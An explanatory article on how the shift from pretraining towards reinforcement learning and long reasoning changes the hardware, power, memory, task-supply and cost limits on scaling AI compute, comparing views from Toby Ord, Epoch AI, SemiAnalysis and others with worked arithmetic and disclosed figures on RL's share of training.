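# How reinforcement learning and inference-heavy scaling change the limits on AI compute

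## How pretraining, reinforcement learning and deployment use chips

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers set by training the model on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Training a leading model occupies thousands of these chips for weeks, and running it for the public occupies chips for as long as people use it. Computing power, or compute, is therefore one of the main limits on how far developers can improve their models.

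Until 2024, AI developers improved their models mostly through larger pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large amount of text. The next approach is usually traced to OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025. Both models relied on large-scale reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the model's weights to favour what scored well. Both also reason at length before they answer, which raises test-time compute, the compute a model uses on one request. Developers have since put a growing share of their chips into RL and long reasoning. Whether that makes further scaling easier or harder depends on the hardware each kind of work needs, and pretraining, RL and deployment (running models for users, also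 called serving) have rather different needs.

### Pretraining

The text for pretraining exists before the run starts, so a chip can work on every position in a passage at once, as an article in ACM Queue explains. Thousands of chips can also work on different passages in parallel. Each copy of the model, usually spread over several chips, predicts every next token in its share of a batch of text. It then computes gradients, which give the direction and size of the change to each weight that would have improved the predictions. The chips average the gradients across all the copies, apply the same change to each copy, and go on to the next batch.

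That averaging forces the chips to work in step. *Agora* (2026) describes standard pretraining as a sequence of global barriers, in which every copy of the model holds identical weights and none moves on until all have exchanged gradients. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that a single slow server stalls the entire job on a cluster of 504 GPUs in 63 servers. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) notes that because the exchange happens so often, developers want the machines in one building, where data has the shortest distance to travel.

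Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a fairly large example of this arrangement. Reflection, an AI developer, pretrained its model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days, using 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. The job recovered from 103 interruptions, and the cluster typically took about an hour to get back near full speed after a restart. Links inside each rack carry far more data per chip than links between racks, so Reflection kept the parts of the model that communicate most with each other in the same rack.

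Newer training methods require less synchronisation between chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind in which separate "islands" of chips train largely on their own and exchange updates only occasionally. Its baseline for frontier training is still a tightly coupled system of identical chips in near-perfect synchronisation.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

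In RL the model generates much of its own training text, and it has to keep generating more because text from older versions of the model goes out of date as the weights change. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes each stage of this loop of generating text and training on it.

1. A controller picks a batch of tasks. A task is an instruction to achieve something in an environment, such as a code repository with a bug in it or a copy of a website.
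2. Chips running the current model (the generators) produce a group of rollouts for each task. A rollout is one complete attempt, including the reasoning and any use of tools.
3. A grader scores every rollout. It may be a program that runs tests or compares answers, or it may be another model.
4. A second set of chips, the trainer, compares the scores within each group, computes gradients and updates the weights.
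5. The new weights go back to the generators, and the loop starts again.

The number of rollouts per question usually ranges from a few to hundreds, according to Patel and AJ's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model with RL on scattered chips connected over the internet. They generated 16 rollouts for each of 256 tasks, or 4,096 in all, before each round of updates.

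The reason for groups lies in how the trainer learns from a score. Under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used for R1, a rollout counts for or against the model only relative to its siblings:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two rollouts in a group of eight solve the task and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The trainer makes the tokens in the successful rollouts more probable and those in the failures less probable. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group even though it used its full share of chip time.

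Only the trainer exchanges gradients, so it behaves like a smaller pretraining cluster and needs the same fast links. A generator needs a copy of the weights, a supply of tasks and somewhere to send finished rollouts, but it doesn't need to communicate with other generators while it works. If the model is too big for one chip, a generator may be a group of chips, which do need fast links among themselves. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts rollouts among the work that is easier to parallelise than pretraining. Patel and AJ note that most environments run on servers with ordinary processors, so they don't need AI chips.

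In the simplest version, all the generators finish before the trainer updates the weights, and then generation starts again. The slowest rollout delays every update, so this works poorly when tasks vary in length. In Beam's RL run, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, but roughly one in fifty took over an hour. Reflection therefore used asynchronous RL, in which generation and weight updates happen at the same time. Generators switch to new weights in the middle of a rollout, so one rollout can contain tokens from several versions of the model. The drawback is staleness, the number of updates made since the version that produced the rollout. In Beam's run, the average token was five versions old when the trainer used it. The run used about 10,500 GPUs, with 3.9 to 5.4 generating rollouts for every one training.

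### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Deployment uses only the generating half of this loop. The model receives a request and produces text, and no trainer computes gradients. Running a model to produce output, whether for users, for rollouts or for a developer's own research, is commonly called inference, and it has two phases.

In the first phase, prefill, the model reads the whole input at once and stores intermediate values for each token in the key-value (KV) cache. In the second phase, decode, it writes the output one token at a time, reading the cache for each new token and adding that token's values to it. imec's *What is your GPU* explains that without the cache, the model would have to reprocess all the text so far for every token it wrote.

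Prefill and decode are limited by different parts of the chip. An AI chip has a processor, which does the arithmetic, and stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM) mounted beside it, which holds the weights and the cache. The chip has to fetch each weight from memory before the processor can use it. In prefill, each fetched weight is used for thousands of input tokens, so the processor stays busy and its speed limits how fast prefill runs. Engineers call such work compute-bound. In decode, the chip has to fetch the weights again for each step, which adds only one token to each text. The processor spends most of its time waiting for memory, so the work is memory-bound.

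Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates inference times for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At four bits each, the weights fill 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so one pass over the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds. For one user who sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, reading the input takes about 1 millisecond, while writing the answer, at one pass per token, takes about 870. These times assume the hardware's rated speeds, and real systems run slower.

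The main remedy is to serve many users together, because one pass over the weights can then produce a token for each of them. On the same figures, a hundred simultaneous users get their thousand tokens each in about 920 milliseconds, only about 50 milliseconds longer than one user alone. The extra time comes from reading the caches, since each user has a separate one. Caches also take up memory, and *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that the memory left over for them can cap the number of simultaneous texts before generation reaches its best speed. Training gets no comparable benefit from larger batches because its processors are already busy, so a batch 32 times as large takes 32 times as long.

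Waiting for memory can leave the processor mostly idle during decode. Nvidia's H20 chip can do about 74 arithmetic operations in the time its memory delivers one byte. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) examines a case of decoding 64 texts at once, which needs only about 11 operations per byte. Even with the memory running at 80% of its rated speed, the processor reaches only 12% of its rated speed (80% × 11/74), so better software for the processor would not help much.

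Rollouts differ from ordinary serving in that the time taken to fill a training batch matters more than the speed of each reply. The weights also keep changing, so caches go out of date. Beam's generators kept the old cache until the model next paused for a tool call, then recomputed the context with the new weights. Partly because of this recomputation, and partly because long tasks keep adding tool output to the context, the generators processed more fresh input tokens than they generated for much of the run. RL on long tasks therefore involves prefill as well as decode, though accounts sometimes suggest it is only decode.

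### Counting the arithmetic

Engineers count arithmetic in FLOP and measure chip speed in FLOP per second. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers such as model weights. To process a token, a model does one multiplication and one addition for each weight it uses. This forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model using N weights, whether the token is input or output. Training on a token takes about 6N FLOP, with 2N for the forward pass and 4N for the backward pass that computes the gradients.

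N is the number of active parameters, which can be far fewer than the total. Many current models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parts. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. It takes about 47 billion FLOP to generate a token and about 140 billion to train on one. Its pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

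The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) adds a term for attention that grows with the length of the text. Reflection put attention at about 2% of the arithmetic in Beam's pretraining. Its share would be considerably larger in rollouts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

The same number of FLOP can take different amounts of chip time, however, because chips rarely run at their peak speed and fall much further short of it in some work than in other work. In an illustrative case, with round numbers that describe no particular system, a model generates some rollouts and the trainer uses every token once. Decode reaches 8% of the chips' peak speed and training reaches 40%.

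- Generation takes 2N FLOP per token and training 6N, so generation does 2/8, or a quarter, of the arithmetic.
- Time is arithmetic divided by speed. Generation needs 2/0.08 = 25 units of chip time and training 6/0.40 = 15.
- Generation therefore takes 25/40 of the chip time, or about 60%.

The result depends heavily on the 8% figure for decode, which is at the low end. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), a paper on planning inference systems, assumes 30% on Nvidia's H100 and 18% on the older A100. The 40% for training is also on the high side. Beam's pretraining reached 21% of peak, and if training in the example ran at that speed, generation's share would fall to a little under half. The example also omits prefill and an extra pass in which many trainers run the finished rollouts through the current weights to get each token's probability.

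The measured share of time spent on generation varies about as widely as the arithmetic above suggests. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) timed RL on an 8-billion-parameter model with stages that ran one after another. An average step lasted 185 seconds, of which generation took 134 (72%), the extra probability pass 18 and training 31. In a second set-up with shorter outputs, generation took around two thirds of the time. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% on a workload with short answers and cite studies of long-output workloads that found over 90%. Some of the generation time is spent waiting for the last few rollouts rather than computing, so these figures are only a rough test of the arithmetic.

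### What discarded rollouts add

The example assumed that the trainer uses every rollout, which it usually doesn't. One source of waste is groups in which all rollouts get the same score, and harder tasks increase this waste. If a model solves a task once in twenty tries, a group of 16 rollouts will consist entirely of failures 44% of the time. At one success in a hundred tries, this rises to 85%. Jaghouar and colleagues kept generating until they had a full batch of rollouts that carried some signal. They put inference compute at roughly four to four and a half times training compute, and named this kind of filtering as a key reason. If no rollouts were discarded, inference compute would be one third of training compute under the 2N-to-6N rule.

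Rollouts are also wasted when they take too long. Reflection set deadlines that depended on the task, discarded rollouts that missed them, and kept a group only if enough of its rollouts had finished. In *INTELLECT-2*, rollouts from outdated weights were also typically useless.

Each discarded rollout takes its full generation time but adds no work for the trainer. The table extends the illustrative case, with training still at 40% of peak, and shows the share of chip time spent on generation.

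| Decode speed, share of peak | Every rollout used | Half discarded | Three quarters discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 63% | 77% | 87% |
| 18% | 43% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 31% | 47% | 64% |

A developer that discards three out of four rollouts spends most of its chip time on generation, even on a chip that decodes fairly efficiently. The share of rollouts a developer discards can matter as much as which chip it buys.

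### Binding constraints

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits total output, so adding more of any other input doesn't help. Suppose an RL system's generators can produce 1,000 usable rollouts an hour, but its trainer can process only 600. The trainer is the binding constraint, so doubling the generators leaves output at 600 and wastes the money spent on them. Doubling the trainer's capacity raises output to 1,000 rather than 1,200, because the generators then become the binding constraint. In practice, Reflection's engineers started more rollouts when the trainer sat waiting and fewer when rollouts piled up. Once the generators were at capacity, starting more rollouts only made each one slower.

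The same reasoning applies to a developer's whole operation, where the inputs are harder to count. A shift from pretraining towards RL and long reasoning could move several limits, and not all in the same direction:

- Site size. Pretraining favours one place with enough power for every chip, while generators could in principle sit elsewhere.
- Network links. Gradients at every step give way to weights travelling out and rollouts travelling back.
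- Memory. Decode depends on how much HBM a chip has and how fast it is, more than on the processor.
- Tasks. Pretraining consumes text. RL consumes tasks with reliable graders, at a difficulty where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.
- Total chips. Rollouts and paying users want the same kind of capacity, so one can crowd out the other.
- Money. A developer pays for a pretraining run before the model earns anything, whereas inference for users brings in revenue as it happens.
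- Time. A model writes a rollout token by token, and a tool may take minutes to respond, so a six-hour rollout stays close to six hours however many chips the developer owns.

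## Three views of what the shift does to the limits on scaling

Some writers expect RL and long reasoning to loosen the limits on compute, because rollouts can run almost anywhere. Others expect tighter limits, mainly because longer reasoning makes every answer take more compute. A third view is that the growth of RL is a one-time step, after which training can grow only as fast as a developer's total compute. Several writers accept premises from more than one view.

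### Looser limits: rollouts on scattered chips

The argument that the shift loosens the limits on scaling starts from the shortage of sites with enough power for a large pretraining run. Epoch AI searched for US gas power plants with spare capacity and found none with more than about 800 megawatts, while training clusters were projected to reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade.

Jaghouar and colleagues, of the start-up Prime Intellect, argue that RL largely escapes this requirement. Training across distant sites has to cope with slow links. In pretraining, the sites can exchange updates less often, cutting traffic up to 100-fold, but each exchange still holds up training and takes longer as models grow. In asynchronous RL, work continues while new weights are sent out. Jaghouar and colleagues think the delay in receiving weights does less harm than a delay in applying gradients, because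 a slightly outdated model can still produce solutions useful for training.

Because generators work independently, they can run on a mix of hardware without slow chips holding up fast ones. In their launch post, Jaghouar and colleagues also describe giving weaker machines shorter reasoning budgets so that they finish at about the same time as stronger ones.

Jaghouar and colleagues also assume that generation will take up a growing share of total compute, because harder tasks leave more rollouts to discard. They therefore expect scattered, mixed hardware to become able to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

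Patel and AJ, of the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, reach a similar conclusion about location by looking at what large developers do. Serving clusters have to be big enough for the busiest hours, so some of their chips sit idle the rest of the time. They say at least one developer uses this idle capacity to generate training data, in effect for free. But they are more cautious than Prime Intellect. They expect further pretraining to need the largest multi-gigawatt sites, and they write that "the jury is out on how decentralized RL can get".

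More recent technical work uses the same division of labour. In *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter*, a talk from the cloud company Modal, Nan Jiang (2026) addresses the problem that available GPUs may not share a region or a fast network. His answer is to keep the trainer on fast links, run the generators wherever GPUs are free, and send them compact weight updates. *ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that distributes rollouts to make RL cheaper.

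The last part of the case is that inference capacity can earn more than it costs. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis gave the example of a developer that spends $10 on inference capacity, earns $50 from it and puts the profit into training. Kourabi and Patel (2026) add that developers have a good use for the extra compute, since they see major capability gains coming from larger RL runs.

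How much this helps depends on how much location limited pretraining in the first place. Epoch AI calculates that 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre could share a 10-gigawatt pretraining run. A 100-day run would take at most five days longer, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. If that is right, RL removes an obstacle that developers could have overcome without it. Epoch AI still expects companies to choose single large campuses where they can get them, because a dispersed network has more points of failure and needs more permits.

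Spreading rollout generation over one company's own data centres is a much smaller step than spreading it over strangers' computers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) forecasts that frontier developers won't turn to strangers' computers, because they can afford to build more efficient data centres of their own.

### Tighter limits: a cost that recurs with every use

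Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, makes the main argument for tighter limits in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025). According to Ord, RL makes a model somewhat better at a given length of answer and also teaches it to make good use of much longer reasoning. He argues that most of the improvement comes from the longer reasoning, so a developer that wants the full benefit of RL has to supply the compute for that reasoning each time someone uses the model.

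The difference between the two kinds of cost shows up in a simple average:

cost per request = training cost / number of requests + inference cost per request

Ord writes that the costs of longer reasoning "can't be made up in volume". Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and answers 100 billion requests, each of which uses one cent of inference. Training adds another cent per request, for a total of two. If the developer doubles its spending on training, the total rises to three cents, but twice as many requests would bring it back to two. If the developer instead gets the same improvement by having the model reason 30 times as long, each request costs 31 cents, and ten times as many requests would lower that only to 30.1 cents.

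The factor of 30 is roughly Ord's figure for the first reasoning models, whose RL added only about 1% to the cost of training. He also points out that frontier developers were already spending more on deployment than on training, so the multiplier applied to their larger expense.

Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if a model needs 100 times the inference compute to reach a given level of ability, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. The first systems to match people at a job might then cost more than the people do. Selling AI would also become less like selling software, where a company pays heavily for development and very little for each extra customer.

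More pretraining also raises the compute needed each time a model is used, which weakens the contrast a little. A larger pretraining run usually produces a larger model, which needs more arithmetic for every token it writes. Ord notes that every request needs this extra compute, whereas a developer can vary the length of reasoning and use, say, 1,000 times as much compute on a hard mathematics problem as on an easy question. For users whose questions are mostly easy, improving a model through longer reasoning could take less compute than improving it through more pretraining.

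Ord doubts that the obvious alternative, putting more compute into RL while keeping answers short, will work for much longer. He estimates from OpenAI's published charts that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Part of the reason may be that a score provides little information to learn from. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) explains that a pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, which may arrive only after thousands or even millions of tokens. If both claims hold, longer reasoning is the main remaining way to get better results from more compute.

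Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) is a direct reply. It accepts that the cost of inference can't be spread across more users, but disputes how long the burden lasts. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability has been falling very roughly five- to tenfold a year, as chips improve, smaller models are trained to imitate larger ones, and newer models need fewer tokens for the same task. At tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Epoch AI warns that the trend may partly reflect benchmarks that overstate what small models can do, and that it could slow.

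This reply seems strong for any particular capability but weaker for the frontier, where each new ability is at its most expensive. If costs fall tenfold a year, a developer can lengthen reasoning tenfold a year without charging more per answer. To lengthen it faster, the developer has to find users who will pay more or divert chips from other users. On this reading, the recurring cost limits the speed of progress but doesn't put a fixed ceiling on it.

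Ord himself described a way that developers could again do the extra computation once, during training, instead of each time a model is used. A developer could let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers directly, and repeat the process with the new model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, training a network to predict the moves it would choose after a long search. Its final version had an Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. Even without search, it played at a professional level, using a small fraction of the computation per move. Ord thought it far from clear that language models could improve as much this way, and noted that no developer was yet known to have done it.

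Other writers expect tighter limits for reasons that have little to do with the price of an answer:

- **Memory.** Patel and AJ expect long tasks and heavier inference to make memory more important in chip design. Epoch AI adds that generation takes more GPU-hours than the gradient calculations because it is memory-bound.
- **Tasks.** Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, describe a trade-off under a fixed budget. Engineers can build a few informative tasks by hand, or have software generate many tasks that are less varied and give weaker signals. The three work at Mechanize, which is in the business of making RL tasks, so they have an interest in the conclusion that quality matters. Epoch AI agrees, however, that without varied, high-quality tasks much of any additional RL compute could go to waste.
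- **Chips for users.** On the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026, Dylan Patel estimated that Anthropic would have to add about four gigawatts of inference capacity just to support its growing revenue, even if its research and training fleet stayed the same size.
- **Time.** Patel and AJ point out that when tasks take longer, so does each round of RL, which slows the whole training process.

Jaghouar and colleagues count low memory needs among the advantages of rollouts, which is compatible with the earlier point about memory speed because their claim is about capacity. A trainer has to store gradients and running statistics for every weight, as well as the weights themselves. A generator doesn't need the gradients or statistics, so it fits on smaller chips, but the speed of their memory still limits how fast it generates text.

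### A one-time step from a small base

Josh You of Epoch AI made a different kind of argument in May 2025. It needs no premise about where rollouts run or what answers cost, only a comparison of growth rates:

1. When the first reasoning models appeared, RL used a small part of the compute that went into training.
2. Developers could therefore expand it very quickly. OpenAI's o3, released four months after o1, had about ten times as much compute for this stage.
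3. Total training compute was growing much more slowly, at about four times a year.
4. No part of training can outgrow the whole for long. Once RL is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

A tenfold increase that took four months would then take about 20 months. Josh You thought RL might reach this point within a year or so and that progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards, though he did not predict that it would stop.

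The arithmetic behind the first two premises shows why the early growth was easy. In the table below, pretraining stays fixed while RL increases tenfold from different starting points.

| RL compute before, as a share of pretraining | RL compute after | Total training compute multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.01 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 |

Ord uses the same reasoning and agrees with Josh You on this point, but they differ over what comes next. Josh You expected RL to keep growing with total compute and to keep producing gains, though more slowly. Ord thinks that once RL has caught up with pretraining, its gains are too small to justify the cost, so most further progress would have to come from longer reasoning.

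Josh You raised reservations about his own forecast. Developers might run out of suitable problems before they run out of chips. They might also need many experiments to find which problems and graders work, which would use compute not counted in the final run. On the other hand, better data and algorithms may have caused much of the early improvement, in which case models could keep improving quickly after compute growth slows.

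### Where the arguments are compatible

The views disagree much less when each limit is considered separately. Ord accepts that inference needs fewer giant data centres than pretraining, and that this would ease the problem of finding enough power in one place. But he also thinks each answer will need more chips. A developer could therefore find sites for its chips easily but still not have enough chips.

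Dispersed rollouts are also partly consistent with Josh You's argument. Suppose a developer uses 40% of its chips for R&D (experiments, data generation and training) and 60% for serving, and a third of the serving chips are idle on average. Filling the idle chips with rollouts would raise R&D from 40% to 60% of the fleet, an increase of half. The developer can do this only once, and after that R&D compute grows with the fleet again. The growth rate would change only if power at single sites had been limiting total compute, or if revenue from inference let the developer buy chips faster. Josh You took the growth of total compute as given, so his conclusion depends on whether either condition holds.

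Some of these views' premises conflict. Idle serving chips can't be a large free resource if users want all the capacity a developer can find. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. Demand will still fall at some hours, but a developer short of chips could sell the spare capacity at a discount to customers willing to wait.

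The two accounts of money conflict in a similar way. Ord counts inference as a growing expense, while Dylan Patel counts it as a source of profit. Who is closer to right depends on whether customers will pay 30 times as much for an answer that takes 30 times as much compute. Even if they will, the answer still uses 30 times as much chip time, so selling such answers would ease the limit on money but worsen the shortage of chips.

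### The questions that divide the views

1. How large has RL become within training? If it is still small, the rapid growth that Josh You described can continue.
2. How much capability does extra RL compute buy, and how much of the gain appears only when the model reasons for longer?
3. Can a frontier developer generate rollouts far from its trainer, or does that work only for smaller models?
4. Do long tasks set a minimum time for a training run that more chips can't shorten?
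5. Does the speed or the supply of memory limit rollouts before the number of processors does?
6. Can developers produce good tasks and graders as fast as they add compute?
7. When users and rollouts need the same chips, how much is left for training?
8. Can revenue from usage pay for growth that developers used to finance with capital raised in advance?
9. Do export controls on chips suited to inference now matter more? Patel and AJ argue that they do, because developers in China who lack such chips can generate fewer rollouts.

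## How large reinforcement learning has become within training

The view that scaling RL is a one-time step depends on RL's current share of training. Developers rarely publish this share, so the early figures are a mix of disclosures and outside estimates, and nearly all of them are small.

Josh You's May 2025 article for Epoch AI collected what outsiders knew about the scale of RL training. Nvidia built its reasoning model Llama-Nemotron Ultra on a Meta model with 405 billion parameters and used 140,000 H100-hours for RL, less than 1% of the compute Meta had used for pretraining. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had only 90 rounds of RL updates, each using 8 rollouts for each of 64 problems. Josh You doubted that he could infer much about frontier models from either one, because both had first learned from reasoning written by other models.

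His only figure for OpenAI was the tenfold increase in compute from o1 to o3, which he read off a chart that the presenters did not explain. On that chart, an early version of o1 scored about 25% on a hard mathematics contest with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. He took the compute axis to mean RL compute, because a model with that little total compute would have scored much worse.

| Model | RL compute | Compared with the base model's pretraining |
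|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 H800-hours | 3.75% of chip time |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 20% of arithmetic |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours, about 10²³ FLOP | under 1% of arithmetic |
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 10²⁰ FLOP | under 0.01% of arithmetic |

### Why the two DeepSeek figures differ

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives the figure for R1-Zero, citing DeepSeek's own paper. The figure for R1 is Ege Erdil's estimate, quoted by Josh You. The two runs differ because DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL alone and gave R1 other training as well, but most of the gap between the figures seems to come from how they were calculated.

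The 3.75% figure is R1-Zero's 100,000 H800-hours of RL divided by the 2,664,000 H800-hours that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists for pretraining the base model that R1-Zero and V3 share. The same report gives only 5,000 hours for V3's own RL and its training on example answers combined, so R1-Zero's RL used at least twenty times as much chip time as V3's. Erdil's estimate compares FLOP instead of chip time, and it assumes that R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens. V3 uses 37 billion parameters (N) per token. Generating each token takes 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N, so 2 trillion tokens come to about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

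The difference in units should actually make the second figure the smaller one, because chips do less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pretraining. In a separate analysis of R&D spending, Epoch AI assumes chips reach 5–20% of peak speed in RL and 15–35% in pretraining. At the RL rates, 100,000 H800-hours produce 0.2–0.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 1–2% of V3's pretraining. Even at full 16-bit speed, the chips would have reached only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Unless R1's run was far longer than R1-Zero's, the estimate of 2 trillion tokens was much too high.

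Chip time is a more useful measure than arithmetic when chips are scarce. If RL runs at 10% of peak throughput and pretraining at 30%, a developer that divides its arithmetic equally between them uses three quarters of its chip time for RL. A claim that RL has "caught up" with pretraining can therefore mean either that it uses as much arithmetic or that it uses as much chip time.

### How soon the gap should have closed

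Josh You compared RL compute with the largest training runs of any developer, which were then somewhat above 10²⁶ FLOP. He assumed that RL compute would keep growing about tenfold every four months, while total training compute grew fourfold a year. Total training compute would then grow by a factor of about 1.6 every four months, so the ratio of total training compute to RL compute would shrink by a factor of about 6.3 (10/1.6) in that time.

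months to close the gap = 4 × log(gap) / log(6.3)

If R1 used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the gap is a factor of about 170 and closes in 11 months. That is the end of 2025, counting from R1's release in January, which fits his expectation of convergence by 2026. If R1 used only 4 × 10²² FLOP, as the chip-hours suggest, the gap is a factor of about 2,500 and closes in 17 months, so a fifteenfold error in the starting point moves the date by only half a year.

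The assumed growth rate matters far more. If RL had grown tenfold a year, the 170-fold gap would have taken five to six years to close. In May 2025, the faster rate was based on a single jump, from o1 to o3.

### What developers have disclosed since

A second jump came two months later, when Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reported that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, which was then five months old. According to TBPN Digest (2025), spending on RL equalled spending on pretraining for the first time in the industry. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, after changes that made training six times as efficient.

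If Grok 3 and Grok 4 had similar amounts of pretraining, RL rose from about a tenth of pretraining to the same size. xAI therefore reached Josh You's crossover slightly early. Another tenfold increase in RL would multiply xAI's total training compute by 5.5, so RL could no longer grow this fast without a much larger total. However, xAI did not say whether it was counting arithmetic or chip time. Equal spending on RL and pretraining suggests chip time, in which case RL's share of the arithmetic was still below half.

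Cursor, which makes a coding tool, went further by starting from other developers' models. According to Digital Applied, Cursor scaled RL twentyfold on an unchanged base model for Composer 1.5, adding more compute than the base model's pretraining had used. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* and *Model Drop* (2026) report that Cursor's own training made up about 85% of the total compute in Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. The rest went into the base model, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

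That 85% includes training other than RL. When Cursor built the previous version on the same base, it first continued pretraining on a large body of code. The ratio is also a poor guide to how the largest developers divide their compute, since a company that starts from a finished base model can devote nearly all of its own chips to later training. Cursor then announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute. Once RL takes up most of the compute budget, a company that wants another tenfold increase in RL has to enlarge the whole budget, and a larger base model becomes worth training.

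Other developers still used far more compute for pretraining than for reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for which pretraining took most of the GPU-hours. The stages after pretraining lasted about nine days, and much of that time went into repeated runs to find good settings. To choose a learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, the team ran four versions on 256 GPUs each for 36 hours, or about 37,000 GPU-hours in total. Counting such trials as training can noticeably change each stage's share of a small project's compute.

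Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that the leading developers were "laser focused on scaling compute for RL" while still refining pretraining. They did not say what share of training compute went to RL.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

The evidence on OpenAI is indirect, and the most informative case is GPT-5. Each earlier numbered GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released months earlier.

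Before reasoning models, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training (all training after pretraining, including RL). Epoch AI estimates that the new RL methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and still get the same performance. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, and the new methods would match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Post-training then rises from 1% of the total to 9%, although spending on it stays the same. Part of RL's growing share could therefore come from smaller pretraining runs, so a rising share alone does not show how fast RL compute is growing.

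Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or to use the savings for far more RL on a smaller model. Larger models take longer to run in environments, and each increase in RL needs new tasks and many experiments. Meanwhile, rivals were ahead in coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI seems to have scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and then released the result. The comparison covers only the final training run, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

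Like Josh You, Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary, because expanding post-training added little to the total only while post-training was a small part of it. Epoch AI expected this to last not much more than a year, and OpenAI was about to bring many more GPUs online. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless good data or RL environments ran short.

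### Pretraining loss in 2026

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 and, in November 2026, published a record of its pretraining progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which are the models after pretraining and before RL. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that it is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results.

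log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the correct next token)

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss per token, where lower is better, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These values mean that the models typically gave the correct token a 37%, 40% and 47% chance, respectively.

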